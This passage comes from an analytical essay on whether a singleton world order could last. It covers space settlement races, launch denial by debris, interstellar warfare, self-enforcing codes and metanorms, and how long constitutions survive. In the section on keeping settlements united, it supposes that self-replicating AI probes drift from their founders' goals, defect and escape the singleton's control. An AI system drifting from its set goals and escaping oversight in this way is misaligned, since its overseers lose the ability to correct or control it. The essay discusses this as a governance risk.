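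How much selection occurs also depends on the length of each journey. According to *Space races*, settlement distances in Hanson's model are short, so selection acts over many generations. Crossing a billion light years takes 100 million generations in hops of 10 light years, but only ten in hops of 100 million light years.

Carl Shulman replied to the idea that selection must favour settlers who care only about expansion. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts until no reachable galaxies are left, and only then start creating those lives.

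The Eudaimonians' probes need to carry some extra instructions. But any such probe already carries an AI system and a vast store of technical information, so the extra instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the usual distance between neighbouring stars. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so the gap would never grow large enough to matter. Error correction would also make mutations in the probes' goals very rare.

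Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep a large share of the resources left after the race, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. His argument makes it plausible that values other than expansion could survive a race. The race would still consume resources, however, since the Eudaimonians would have to burn them too while it lasted. It would also end with two independent civilisations, so the argument supports lasting values better than it supports a singleton.

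### The case against spreading out

Some writers think humanity should avoid creating distant settlements. In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that large-scale expansion into space would increase the risk of catastrophe. The technology that could deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also direct one toward it. Colonies would be suited to tyranny, because whoever controlled the air and water could control everyone. Over time, settlers would diverge culturally and then biologically, with no common government to settle their quarrels. Deudney favours putting off colonisation and using space for purposes on Earth, such as monitoring arms agreements.

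In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Phil Torres, now known as Émile P. Torres, drew on Deudney's work, evolutionary biology and international relations theory, and concluded that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. Settlers on different worlds would evolve into different species with different aims. They would have very powerful weapons, and no government could police them across such distances. Settlers 10 light years from their neighbours would see the neighbours' weapons only as they were 10 years earlier. Each side might attack first out of fear that the other was about to.

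A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture of a war of all against all largely flawed and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Torres's argument depends on settlements diverging and on a surprise attack having a good chance of disarming its victim. If settlements could preserve their founders' values or survive a first strike, fear would be a much weaker reason to attack. Before large-scale colonisation begins, a singleton could also decide which settlers leave and what they take.

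### Three ways to keep settlements united

A singleton could settle space first with its own loyal AI systems. Shulman suggests that its probes could carry either fixed goals or instructions to obey orders sent later. Later orders would let the singleton correct its mistakes, but a faction that seized the transmitter could take control of every settlement.

However reliable the systems were, some might drift from their original goals. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If each had a settlement, each settlement's chance of ever drifting would have to be below about 7 in a trillion to give even odds that none did. A singleton should therefore expect defectors. A settlement that drifted at the frontier could keep expanding into empty space, while one deep inside loyal territory would have no empty stars nearby to claim and could be resisted by all its neighbours.

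*AGI and Lock-in* suggests forbidding unauthorised departure, which would keep rivals from reaching the frontier. The ban would have to work every time, because a single self-replicating probe could found a new civilisation. If a probe escaped at 50 per cent of light speed and the authorities launched a ship at 60 per cent ten years later, they would catch the probe after another 50 years, 30 light years from home. If the probe travelled as fast as any ship could, they would never catch it. A radio warning would still overtake it, so loyal outposts along its route could prepare. A ban would therefore be much more effective if the singleton had already settled the surrounding stars.

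Another approach is to give every settlement identical goals and agreed procedures for settling differences. If two settlements both want an empty star between them, for example, a rule could give it to the nearer one, or to the older one if the distances are equal, so neither has to wait for a judge. But a settlement whose goals have drifted may stop following the rule, or falsely claim that it still does. The procedures help only if they include ways for neighbours to check on one another and respond to violations, and if the neighbours are strong enough to carry out the response.

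### Control of access to space

For now, anyone leaving Earth has to launch from its surface, so control of launches could determine who settles space. In a November 2026 podcast summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the country could then keep its rivals out of space. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to exclude rivals but hold back from using it.

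The US Space Force already counts space control among its core functions. *An Opportunity of Global Significance for the US Space Force* (Fox, 2026) quotes the service's doctrine, in which the goal is enough control to let friendly forces operate when and where they choose and to deny an adversary the same freedom. This goal concerns military conflict and doesn't amount to a plan to stop others from settling space.

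Debris would be a crude way to block departure. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a tentative research note, estimates the expected number of fatal collisions during a launch as

nσvT,

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the relative speed and T is the time spent in the crowded region. A rocket leaving the Earth crosses that region in about eight minutes, so at present it should expect one fatal collision in about two million launches. Suppose that satellites collided in a runaway chain reaction and made space 500,000 times more dangerous. A launch would then expect 0.25 fatal collisions, and its chance of getting through would be e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent. Successful launches would cost about 28 per cent more, but people could still leave.

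A state could deliberately put much more debris into orbit. The note estimates that about a million tons of ordinary debris, at the worst sizes and altitudes, would make conventional launches infeasible without better protection. But shielding could protect against much of it, and the state would have to keep replacing small fragments as they fell out of orbit. The debris would also spread around the Earth and obstruct the state's own launches along with its rivals'. The strategy would make more sense for a state that already had a self-sustaining base beyond the Earth and no longer needed to launch. Other states would have time to react, since nobody could put thousands of tons of debris into orbit quickly or secretly.

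### Attack and defence between the stars

If settlers do escape, the danger they pose depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) analysed a war between two galaxies whose civilisations had reached the limits of known physics. He concluded that defence has a strong advantage if both sides are equally capable and paranoid. Wiblin presented the analysis for 80,000 Hours in 2026, using galaxies 2.5 million light years apart and three types of weapon:

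- **Lasers.** If power stations around stars throughout a galaxy fired together, they might deliver 10^35 watts to a planet. Blowing up the Earth takes about 10^32 joules, so this would take about a thousandth of a second. The victim would get no warning. But the attacker would be aiming at where the target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a planet on a predictable orbit but not a habitat that moved at random.
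- **Fast projectiles.** These could steer toward moving targets. At 90 per cent of light speed, however, they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch. A defender could push them off course with lasers for much less energy than the attacker spent on launching them.
- **Invasion fleets.** Ships would have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. They would then fight a whole civilisation with no supplies from home.

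A well-prepared defender would spread its people across billions of moving habitats. Wiblin infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that even a civilisation with no moral objection to conquest would gain more by using its own galaxy than by attacking another.

Secession would probably begin over much shorter distances, where the defender's advantage is smaller. At Proxima Centauri, a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive only about six months after the light from its launch. Lasers would still have trouble hitting moving targets. An engine that accelerated a habitat at a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity could move it about 35 million kilometres in the 8.5 years between the light used to aim leaving the habitat and the beam reaching it. But planets and large structures around stars could not dodge, and a young settlement would depend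 on them.

Strong defence makes secession easier, because the singleton can't retake a settlement that leaves. It also makes secession less dangerous to the other settlements, because the defector can't conquer them. If loyal settlements held every other star, one defector would keep a single system out of 100 billion. The singleton would lose its claim to supremacy there, but little else would change. If most stars were still empty, the same defector could claim a large part of the galaxy and defend it forever.

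If attack has the advantage, loyal neighbours can destroy a defector if they discover it in time, but the defector can also destroy them. The singleton would then need to inspect its settlements constantly, which is hard when all news from a settlement is years old.

These conclusions could fail if weapons beyond known physics are possible. For example, one settlement might trigger vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Distance would not protect the other settlements, so a single hostile one could end the whole civilisation.

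### One singleton or many?

Suppose every settlement keeps the founders' values, but none can exchange messages with the others quickly enough to be useful. Bostrom allows shared values to count as an agency, but he also allows separate singletons in regions that can't affect one another.

Settlements in galaxies that can never affect one another would therefore be separate singletons, however similar their values. Settlements around neighbouring stars can affect one another, so they are either parts of one singleton or separate powers, depending on how they behave. They act as one agency, even without a capital, if they divide empty stars by a common rule and join together against any settlement that breaks it. They are separate powers if they merely happen to approve of the same things and would ignore a neighbour that broke the rule.

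Unity across a galaxy would therefore be a matter of degree. Each settlement might be able to coordinate with neighbours a few light years away but not with settlements 100,000 light years away. A chain of local enforcement could still cover the whole galaxy, unless a large region drifted from the shared rules together. Neighbours within that region would then agree with one another, and the rest of the galaxy might not learn of the change for tens of thousands of years.

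### Alien civilisations

*AGI and Lock-in* treats aliens as the main exception to its claim that a dominant institution could prevent disruption, because they might already be more powerful than the institution at first contact. An institution that had halted technological development to protect its values would be at a particular disadvantage.

Nobody knows how likely such a meeting is. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if life on Earth died out or never produced another intelligent species. Aliens who would settle here in our absence would presumably also come within reach of a singleton that survived here long enough.

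We have seen no sign of alien civilisations so far. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that matter around each star intercepts less than 1 per cent of its light. Under Hanson's model, colonisation could still have happened earlier, because settlers who hurried after the frontier could have left many resources unused and a few systems like ours untouched. Wiblin argues that there is probably no hostile galaxy-wide civilisation nearby, because it could easily destroy a planet on an orbit as predictable as the Earth's, and the Earth still exists.

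By Bostrom's definition, a human order with aliens within reach would no longer be a singleton. It might still last, because strong defence would protect each side from the other. But humans united under a world government would face an outside power again. The aliens would give human settlements a common enemy and a reason to stay together, but a settlement near the border could also ask them for weapons and recognition, as the American colonies asked France.

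## How a universal code could enforce itself

Distant settlements could act as one power without a capital if each enforced the same rules on its neighbours. States or individuals on Earth might do the same. The result would be a rule-based order, a singleton consisting of a code or constitution whose enforcement doesn't depend on one ruler's will. In an agent-based order, by contrast, an identifiable ruler, assembly or AI system makes the decisions.

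Bostrom thinks a moral code whose followers favour one another could become universal if enough agents accepted it and could monitor and enforce compliance well enough. A small model gives a rough estimate of how many followers the code would need.

### The threshold for joining

Suppose that following the code costs each agent c, for example in taxes or lost opportunities. An agent whom everyone treated as a member would gain B in favours. A share f of all agents follows the code, and followers recognise one another's compliance with probability q. If agents meet at random and outsiders get no favours, a follower gains fqB on average. Joining therefore pays when

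fqB > c, or f > c/(qB).

With B = 10 and c = 3, the thresholds are:

| Chance of recognising compliance | Share of followers needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% |

If followers recognise compliance less than 30 per cent of the time, joining never pays, even when everyone else has joined.

Membership becomes more valuable as more people follow the code, so people keep joining when the number of followers is above the threshold and keep leaving when it is below. The only stable outcomes are therefore that everyone follows the code or that nobody does.

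If followers always recognised compliance, a universal code could lose 60 per cent of them and still recover, because the remaining 40 per cent would be above the threshold. If they recognised it only half the time, the same loss would destroy the code. A code could also collapse without first losing any followers if new encryption cut the chance of recognising compliance from 50 to 25 per cent. Membership would then be worth only 2.5, less than it costs, even with everyone following the code.

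A new code starts below the threshold, so it needs followers who deal mainly with one another. Suppose only 5 per cent of the world follows it, but followers have half their dealings with one another. Under perfect detection, membership is then worth about 5, and the group can survive. It will grow if newcomers can join the same circle. Religious and merchant communities have often had this structure.

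### Who bears the cost of punishing

Followers may lose nothing by withholding a favour, but they might also have to give up profitable trade with a violator or blockade a state. Everyone benefits from this enforcement, so each follower would prefer that someone else did it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe how people who cooperate but never punish take advantage of those who do both.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986, and Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt his models in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). Twenty agents repeatedly get a chance to break a rule. A violator gains 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. Any agent that sees the violation can take 9 points from the violator but loses 2 by doing so. More successful agents leave more copies of their strategies in the next generation. In most situations, agents lose more than they gain by punishing,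 so they gradually stop punishing and start breaking the rule.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish anyone who sees a violation and doesn't punish it. In all five of his runs, each 100 generations long, agents came to obey the original rule. According to *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022), laboratory experiments and studies of real communities provide evidence that such metanorms exist.

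Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations, agents almost always obeyed the rule, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run they usually stopped obeying it.

A calculation for a single witness helps to explain why. Let S be the chance that any given agent sees the violation. In the model, each of the 18 other bystanders has the same chance of noticing that the witness did nothing. If they all punish whenever they notice, the witness can expect to lose

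18 × 9 × S = 162S

by letting the violation pass. Punishing the violator costs 2, so letting it pass is cheaper when S is below about 1.2 per cent. Once agents have become so cautious that they break the rule only when almost nobody can see, those who neglect to punish also escape notice. Agents that punish less then do better, and eventually violations become safe again.

The result also depends on very heavy penalties for those who fail to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both these penalties and the payoff punishers lose by imposing them to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller penalties more realistic, since people who complain to a latecomer rarely complain as much to colleagues who said nothing. In the calculation for a single witness, these reductions raise the break-even value of S to about 12 per cent.

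Surprisingly, the norm became more secure when agents had more to gain by breaking it. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain for a violation from 3 to 10, agents obeyed the norm in almost all runs. Agents took more risks, so others saw more violations, and anyone who failed to punish was more likely to be caught. This worked only because the model gave each agent a single tendency to punish, which applied both to violators and to those who let violations pass. If agents could punish the first group without punishing the second, the metanorm would face the same problem as the original norm.

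A universal code that people almost never break might therefore lose its enforcers without anyone noticing. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) discusses a possible remedy. Groups often have "silly rules", which don't directly affect anyone's welfare. These give people more chances to see whether others obey rules and punish violations, so they can tell whether the group still enforces its important rules.

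Other research suggests that punishment need not be such a burden. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) points out that punishers are at less of a disadvantage when violators are rare, because they seldom have to punish anyone. Scientific American describes a later model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which a lone punisher loses out, but a larger group of punishers can reduce the burden on each. If stopping a violator takes 100 units of effort, a hundred followers can contribute one each. People can also refuse to punish until enough others are willing, and they do tend to coordinate in this way, according to field research cited in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*.

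A code with few violators takes few resources to enforce, but its followers find it hard to tell who would enforce it. Regular inspections could help, because followers would notice if an inspector didn't come, even when there were no violations to find.

### Why a lasting code may still be a bad one

Punishment can sustain a rule whether or not the rule is useful. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Almost any behaviour can persist if the penalty for disobeying is greater than the burden of obeying and people are willing to impose it.

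The threshold model shows how a universal code could enforce itself even if it benefits nobody. Suppose the code requires everyone to burn goods worth 3 each year. If everyone follows the code and detection is perfect, a person who stops burning goods saves 3 but loses favours worth 10, so each person keeps burning them. Everyone would be better off by 3 if they all dropped the requirement together and kept doing one another favours, but anyone who proposed this might look like a violator.

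Real groups enforce harmful rules too. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of cultures that punish violations of sexual purity. If a universal code survived for a thousand years, that would therefore be evidence that its followers could enforce it, but not that it was good for them. A harmful universal code would also have no rivals with better rules to displace it.

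### Law without a central enforcer

Boycotts deter wrongdoing only if people agree about what is wrong. Suppose a merchant can gain 6 by delivering bad wool. The merchant has ten customers, each worth 1 in future business, and all of them would leave a merchant they thought had cheated. If seven leave, cheating doesn't pay. But if only five think the wool was bad enough to count as cheating, the merchant loses 5 and still comes out ahead.

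*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) bases a theory of law on coordination of this kind. In its model, no government imposes penalties, and collective punishment alone deters wrongdoers. Hadfield and Weingast chose this starting point because, as they explain elsewhere, most accounts of the rule of law assume either a powerful enforcer or people who naturally like to obey. Neither assumption explains how legal order arises where there was none.

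According to Econlib's summary of their argument, a legal order differs from other social orders in having an institution that maintains a shared classification of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. People then know what others will punish and can join in punishing it without fear of acting alone. Even a government needs a good deal of this private enforcement to sustain the rule of law, so the argument also applies to singletons with rulers.

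Hadfield and Weingast mention several historical cases, including medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe. From about 930 to 1262, Iceland had courts, a national assembly and a lawspeaker who recited the laws, but no king, army or police. People who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment themselves, with help from relatives and allies. A court could outlaw a serious offender, after which anyone could kill him. Sheltering an outlaw was also an offence, which made this rule a kind of metanorm.

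The system lasted more than three centuries. But by the thirteenth century, a few families had acquired most of the chieftaincies and were strong enough to fight one another instead of accepting judgments. After decades of civil war, the Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway. Iceland is good evidence that a society can have law without a central enforcer, but it had only tens of thousands of people, and none of them had weapons that could destroy the rest.

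### States that bind one another

A world of nuclear powers would need stronger restraints. Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that security now requires a world government based on mutual restraint. He calls this a "negarchy", to distinguish it from anarchy, where no common authority exists, and hierarchy, where some are subordinate to others. His historical model is the early United States, whose founding states bound themselves together and divided power so that no one could easily monopolise it.

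In the proposal Jebari and Adler describe, states would reduce their forces, separate the parts of their weapons systems and slow the procedures for using them. Several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use a weapon of mass destruction. For example, a country might store its warheads apart from its missiles, with three locks controlled by the country itself, a rival and an international agency. This would preserve some deterrence without giving all the weapons to a central government.

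Deudney wants to avoid a world state mainly because governments also kill their own subjects, and no one could escape a world tyranny. He thinks a world government could do without much of the machinery of a modern state, because it would have no foreign enemies.

Requiring several authorities to approve an attack makes an unjustified one much less likely, but it may also slow action against a real violator. If each of three authorities had an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an unjustified attack, all three would approve it in only one case in a thousand. But if each also had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking action against a state that was secretly rearming, at least one would block it about 27 per cent of the time.

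Campbell Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that this weakness would force the system to become a world state after all. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and even a few can be decisive. An authority that had to disarm every state and prevent secret rearmament would therefore need extensive powers of inspection and force. Craig also thinks only the United States could set up and run the liberal order Deudney wants, so Russia and China would refuse to join. Its members would then have to stay armed against the countries that stayed out.

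Craig's main historical evidence comes from 1946, when American officials drew up plans for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections run largely by Western officials while the United States still had its bombs. The Americans feared secret Soviet bomb-making so much that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was inadequate. The final version, the Baruch Plan, would have let the United Nations Security Council act against violators without any veto, and the Soviet Union did not accept it.

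These events show how hard it is to get rivals to disarm when one of them would control the process. They are weaker evidence against a system in which each side holds one of the locks from the beginning. But shared locks protect only the weapons that states declare, so Craig's objection about hidden ones remains.

### When a code amounts to one agency

A system that controlled only nuclear weapons would probably not be a singleton in Bostrom's strict sense. It might prevent threats to itself, but it would leave taxation and most other major features of the world to separate states. It would come much closer if it also settled borders, allocated territory in space and controlled every new weapon.

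The followers of a singleton's code also need a way to respond together to unforeseen situations. Suppose that everyone boycotts any state that builds nuclear weapons, and someone invents a different weapon that is just as destructive. If half the world starts a new boycott and the other half buys the weapon, the followers have not made a common decision, even though they all still boycott nuclear states. If they have an agreed procedure for classifying the new weapon, and all act on the result, they behave much more like a single agency. The procedure could be a vote, a court or a fixed principle precise enough for everyone to apply in the same way.

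Bostrom's other example of a singleton without a ruler is a set of cultures that have all come to hold the same values. They would need fewer penalties, because they would already want the same things. But as with copies of one mind, the values would have to be impersonal, since nations that each want to lead the world are rivals.

These cultures would also need similar factual beliefs. Two countries might both want to save as many lives as possible, yet one might see a system for deflecting asteroids as protection while the other saw it as a weapon. Each would have to know that the other shared its values, since a peaceful state will still arm itself against a neighbour it wrongly believes is hostile. Even then, they would need common conventions for choices that their values left open, such as who gets an empty star.

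Partial agreement on values could be enough if combined with favours. Suppose that 35 per cent of all agents would follow the code whatever the consequences because they believe in it. With the earlier numbers and perfect detection, they exceed the 30 per cent threshold, so everyone else is better off joining. As long as they keep their beliefs, the share of followers can't fall below 35 per cent and the code can't collapse. If followers recognised compliance only half the time, believers would have to make up more than 60 per cent of the population to have the same effect.

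### How a code could break down

People may secretly break a code while collecting the favours it provides. Let e be the chance that followers mistake a pretender for a genuine follower. Pretending is then worth feB, so genuine compliance pays only when

f(q − e)B > c.

An agent that complies with the code gives up 3 units of payoff. If everyone else complies, genuine followers are recognised 90 per cent of the time and pretenders pass 50 per cent of the time, the agent gains 4 units more in return than it would by pretending, so complying is worthwhile. If pretenders pass 70 per cent of the time, it gains only 2 units more, which is less than it gives up, so everyone has a reason to pretend.

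In this example, a violator who is denied all favours loses at most 10. That may deter tax evasion, but not an attempt to take over the world. If supremacy is worth 1,000 to someone and a secret weapons programme has a 2 per cent chance of achieving it, the attempt is worth 20 on average. Exclusion would not be enough to deter it, so followers would also need to be able to find and defeat such a programme, perhaps with an AI enforcer that rivals had built together.

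A large bloc could also leave openly. If everyone complies and detection is perfect, each member's net gain is 10 − 3 = 7. If members of a breakaway bloc can favour one another without any loss to themselves, and the value of those favours is proportional to the bloc's size, the bloc needs more than 70 per cent of the population to do better outside. But people don't need the whole world as trading partners. If a bloc with 20 per cent of the population could provide the full benefit of 10, and smaller blocs proportionally less, any bloc with more than 14 per cent would gain by leaving. A universal code is therefore much safer when its members depend on partners all over the world than when a few large regions can supply themselves.

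Followers may also disagree about who belongs. From 1378, rival popes in Rome and Avignon each claimed to lead the same Church and excommunicated the other's supporters, although the two groups shared nearly all their beliefs. In the threshold model, an even split over membership leaves each side with half of the population. If followers always recognise compliance, the threshold is 30 per cent and both sides can survive as rivals. If they recognise it only half the time, the threshold rises to 60 per cent and the code collapses everywhere.

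Enforcing a rule can cause conflict when followers interpret it differently. Suppose a code forbids aggression, and one state sabotages another's laboratory because it believes the laboratory is making a forbidden weapon. Some followers see the sabotage as enforcement, while others see it as aggression. Each group punishes the other and considers its own penalties lawful. A metanorm makes this worse, because both groups also punish states that refuse to take sides.

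Hadfield and Weingast's common classification would prevent much of this if everyone accepted the same institution as its steward. The steward would need no soldiers, because the code's followers would carry out its judgments. But an institution that could decide whom the whole world boycotts would have a large part of a ruler's power, and factions would have good reason to try to capture it.

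## Whether rulers or rules would last longer

Orders with and without a ruler overlap, though they tend to fail in different ways. One ruler can't decide everything and so still needs laws, while an order without a ruler needs some institution to classify hard cases.

Any lasting order has to notice threats, settle unclear cases, adapt to new conditions, enforce its decisions and replace its own parts. For example, a world order might ban nuclear and biological weapons, and then a laboratory might build a tiny machine that copies itself and destroys crops but is neither nuclear nor biological.

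A dictator who hears about the machine can ban it the same day, while inspectors enforcing a fixed list of weapons might find it and have no authority to seize it because it isn't on the list. But the general in charge of the laboratory might hide it from the dictator to use it in a coup, and a dictator who learned of it might keep it. Inspectors from several independent bodies would find it harder to hide the machine.

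A dictator also relies on guards who might defect. If all the followers of a code enforce it, conspirators have no headquarters to seize, but each follower would rather let someone else punish violators.

Rules have their clearest advantage when an order has to replace the people who run it. Eight American presidents have died in office, four by assassination, and each time the vice president took over peacefully, whereas few dictatorships could replace eight dead rulers without a fight.

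Nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule, so a ruling agent adapts more easily than a rule does. But the agent's aims can change, or a faction can capture it. To capture a rule, conspirators have to change what a great many people think it requires.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in a 1957 lecture, published in 1958 and quoted in Harvard University's *legal theory*. A rule bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases", where someone has to decide.

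He later called this feature of law its open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explains that law has to work mainly through general rules because nobody could direct each person separately. A dictator's decrees have to be general for the same reason. A ruler with eight billion subjects needs officials to interpret the decrees, and can personally answer very few of the officials' questions. An AI ruler with enough copies to watch everyone could direct each person separately, so it might need far fewer general rules. It would still have to work out what its own goals required in each case.

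Hart's critic Lon Fuller went further and insisted that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself, according to Schauer (2008) in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller imagined local patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the purpose of the rule may not require keeping it out. If Fuller was right, even apparently easy cases require someone to judge what a rule is for.

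Founders can still influence how much freedom judges have. Brian Bix argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart's case for judicial discretion rested mainly on policy and not on the nature of language. Founders could order judges to apply a rule's words literally and ignore its purpose. This would reduce the judges' power, but it would also let the laboratory keep its machine.

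Bix also explains that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had used "open texture" differently, to mean that words might become vague in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. Most legal systems can ignore such circumstances, but an order that lasted a million years would probably encounter many. One example would be a citizen who buys eleven million copies of herself to win an election.

### Does every code have a hidden ruler?

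Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that all laws need interpretation, and that the authority to interpret them comes from the sovereign. He also denied that laws could bind the sovereign, because that would require a judge with the power to punish the sovereign, and that judge would then be the real sovereign. Binding the judge by law would require a second judge above the first, and so on without end. On this view, every rule-based order contains a hidden agent, whoever has the final say on what the rules mean.

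But a court can have the last word without being free to rule however it likes. Hart compared a final court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings are final, but the players also know the rules and can tell when a ruling is wrong. If the scorer ignored the rules often enough, the players would be playing a different game and might quit. A court that relies on others to carry out its judgments faces a similar limit.

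Sometimes no single body has the final say on what a rule means. When President William Henry Harrison died in 1841, the US Constitution left it unclear whether Vice President John Tyler became president or only took over the president's duties. Tyler claimed the full office. This interpretation favored him, but it succeeded only because Congress accepted it and seven later vice presidents followed the precedent. A constitutional amendment settled the question in 1967.

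Founders can also divide interpretation deliberately among bodies that check one another. Suppose that a court has a 1 per cent chance per decade of falling under a faction's control. A single supreme court then has about a 63 per cent chance of capture at some point in a thousand years. If three courts share the work and two must agree, the result depends on what happens to a captured court:

- If the others can restore it before the next decade begins, a faction must capture two courts in the same decade. The chance of this in a thousand years is about 3 per cent.
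- If a captured court stays captured, the chance that a faction will control at least two courts by the end is about 70 per cent, which is worse than with a single court.

Dividing power therefore helps only if the uncorrupted parts can repair the corrupted ones. The calculation also assumes that the risks to each court are independent, but a faction that appealed to judges everywhere could capture all three courts together.

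A rule-based order needs agents but not a hidden ruler. It becomes an agent-based order when one person or body can change what the rules mean at will and everyone else still obeys.

### How long national constitutions last

National constitutions provide the best data on how long written rules survive. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutional systems that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. By the end of that period, governments had replaced 518 and formally suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. In this study, a constitution ends when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure.

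Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Elkins and colleagues estimate that half of all constitutions end within 18 years and that only 19 per cent last 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median of 19 years. The average was 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa. The overall average fell from 21 years before the First World War to 12 afterwards.

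The 2007 paper treats ambitious heads of government as the main danger to constitutions. A president who dislikes a limit can obey it, change it through amendment or a favourable interpretation, or discard the constitution. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments in the 1990s and 2000s that let them run again. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another.

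This helps explain why flexible constitutions last longer. Suppose escaping a limit is worth 10 units of political effort to a president. Getting an amendment takes 4 units, while discarding the constitution takes 7 because people will resist. The president will seek an amendment. But if a stricter procedure raises the effort needed for an amendment to 9, discarding the constitution becomes the easier choice.

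Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years if it is easy to amend, compared with 13 per cent if it is difficult to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if a court could review laws against them. Approval by a referendum or an elected convention helped them last in democracies but not in dictatorships. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, longer constitutions were slightly more durable than shorter ones.

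*The Endurance of National Constitutions* sorts the features that help a constitution last into flexibility, specificity and inclusion (many groups taking part in making and maintaining it). These are only tendencies, and the US Constitution is an exception. It is the oldest still in force, although Ginsburg and Melton consider it hard to amend, not particularly detailed, and the work of a small group that ignored its instructions, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

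A flexible constitution may also survive by changing its content. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of constitutional texts before and after changes. The features of the earlier and later versions had a correlation of 0.98 after a year with amendments, but only 0.53 after a replacement. If the effects of amendments multiplied, about 31 such years would change a constitution as much as a typical replacement does, but it would still count as the same constitution.

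Even the better survival rate is low for a lasting singleton. A constitution with a 70 per cent chance of surviving each half-century would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. The true chance could be higher, because Elkins and colleagues found that the risk generally declines with age. But countries do replace old constitutions, as Sweden did in 1974 after 165 years.

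### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. In the example above, such a ban means the president must either obey the limit or discard the constitution. If resistance would make the president's loss from discarding it greater than 10, the president obeys. Otherwise the ban makes the whole constitution less secure.

Bolivia's 1828 constitution prohibited all amendments until 1838, but the country adopted another constitution in 1831. In 1884, the French parliament banned any proposal to abolish the republican form of government. In July 1940, weeks after Germany defeated France, parliament gave full powers to Marshal Pétain, who ended the Republic.

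Honduras got around an unamendable clause without replacing its constitution. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade anyone to amend the limit. In 2015, the Supreme Court declared the limit inapplicable, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. A clause that legislators can't change may therefore give more power to the judges who interpret it.

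Germany's unamendable clauses, including those protecting human dignity, democracy and the federal system, have survived since 1949. But no large majority has seriously tried to remove them, and the constitution also allows the German people to adopt a new one. These cases are too few to show how often unamendable clauses succeed, but they show that a legal ban on change works only if people are willing to enforce it.

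### Why a world constitution would be different

A world constitution might last considerably longer than a national one, because a world state would have no neighbours and face no foreign armies. Elkins and colleagues found that national constitutions are more likely to be replaced after defeat in war and when neighbouring countries adopt new constitutions. They also identified 89 foreign occupations, 42 of which were associated with a new constitution.

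Ambitious leaders, coups and internal crises would remain. Ethnic diversity also increases the risk, and a world state would be more diverse than any country. If technology continued to change, the constitution would need to adapt. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph, an emphasis that would seem odd today.

Replacing a constitution doesn't necessarily break up a state or even change how it is governed. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian. A world government could likewise replace its constitution every 20 years and remain a singleton. The data are therefore better evidence about whether rules last than about whether political unity does.

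### The AI Nanny

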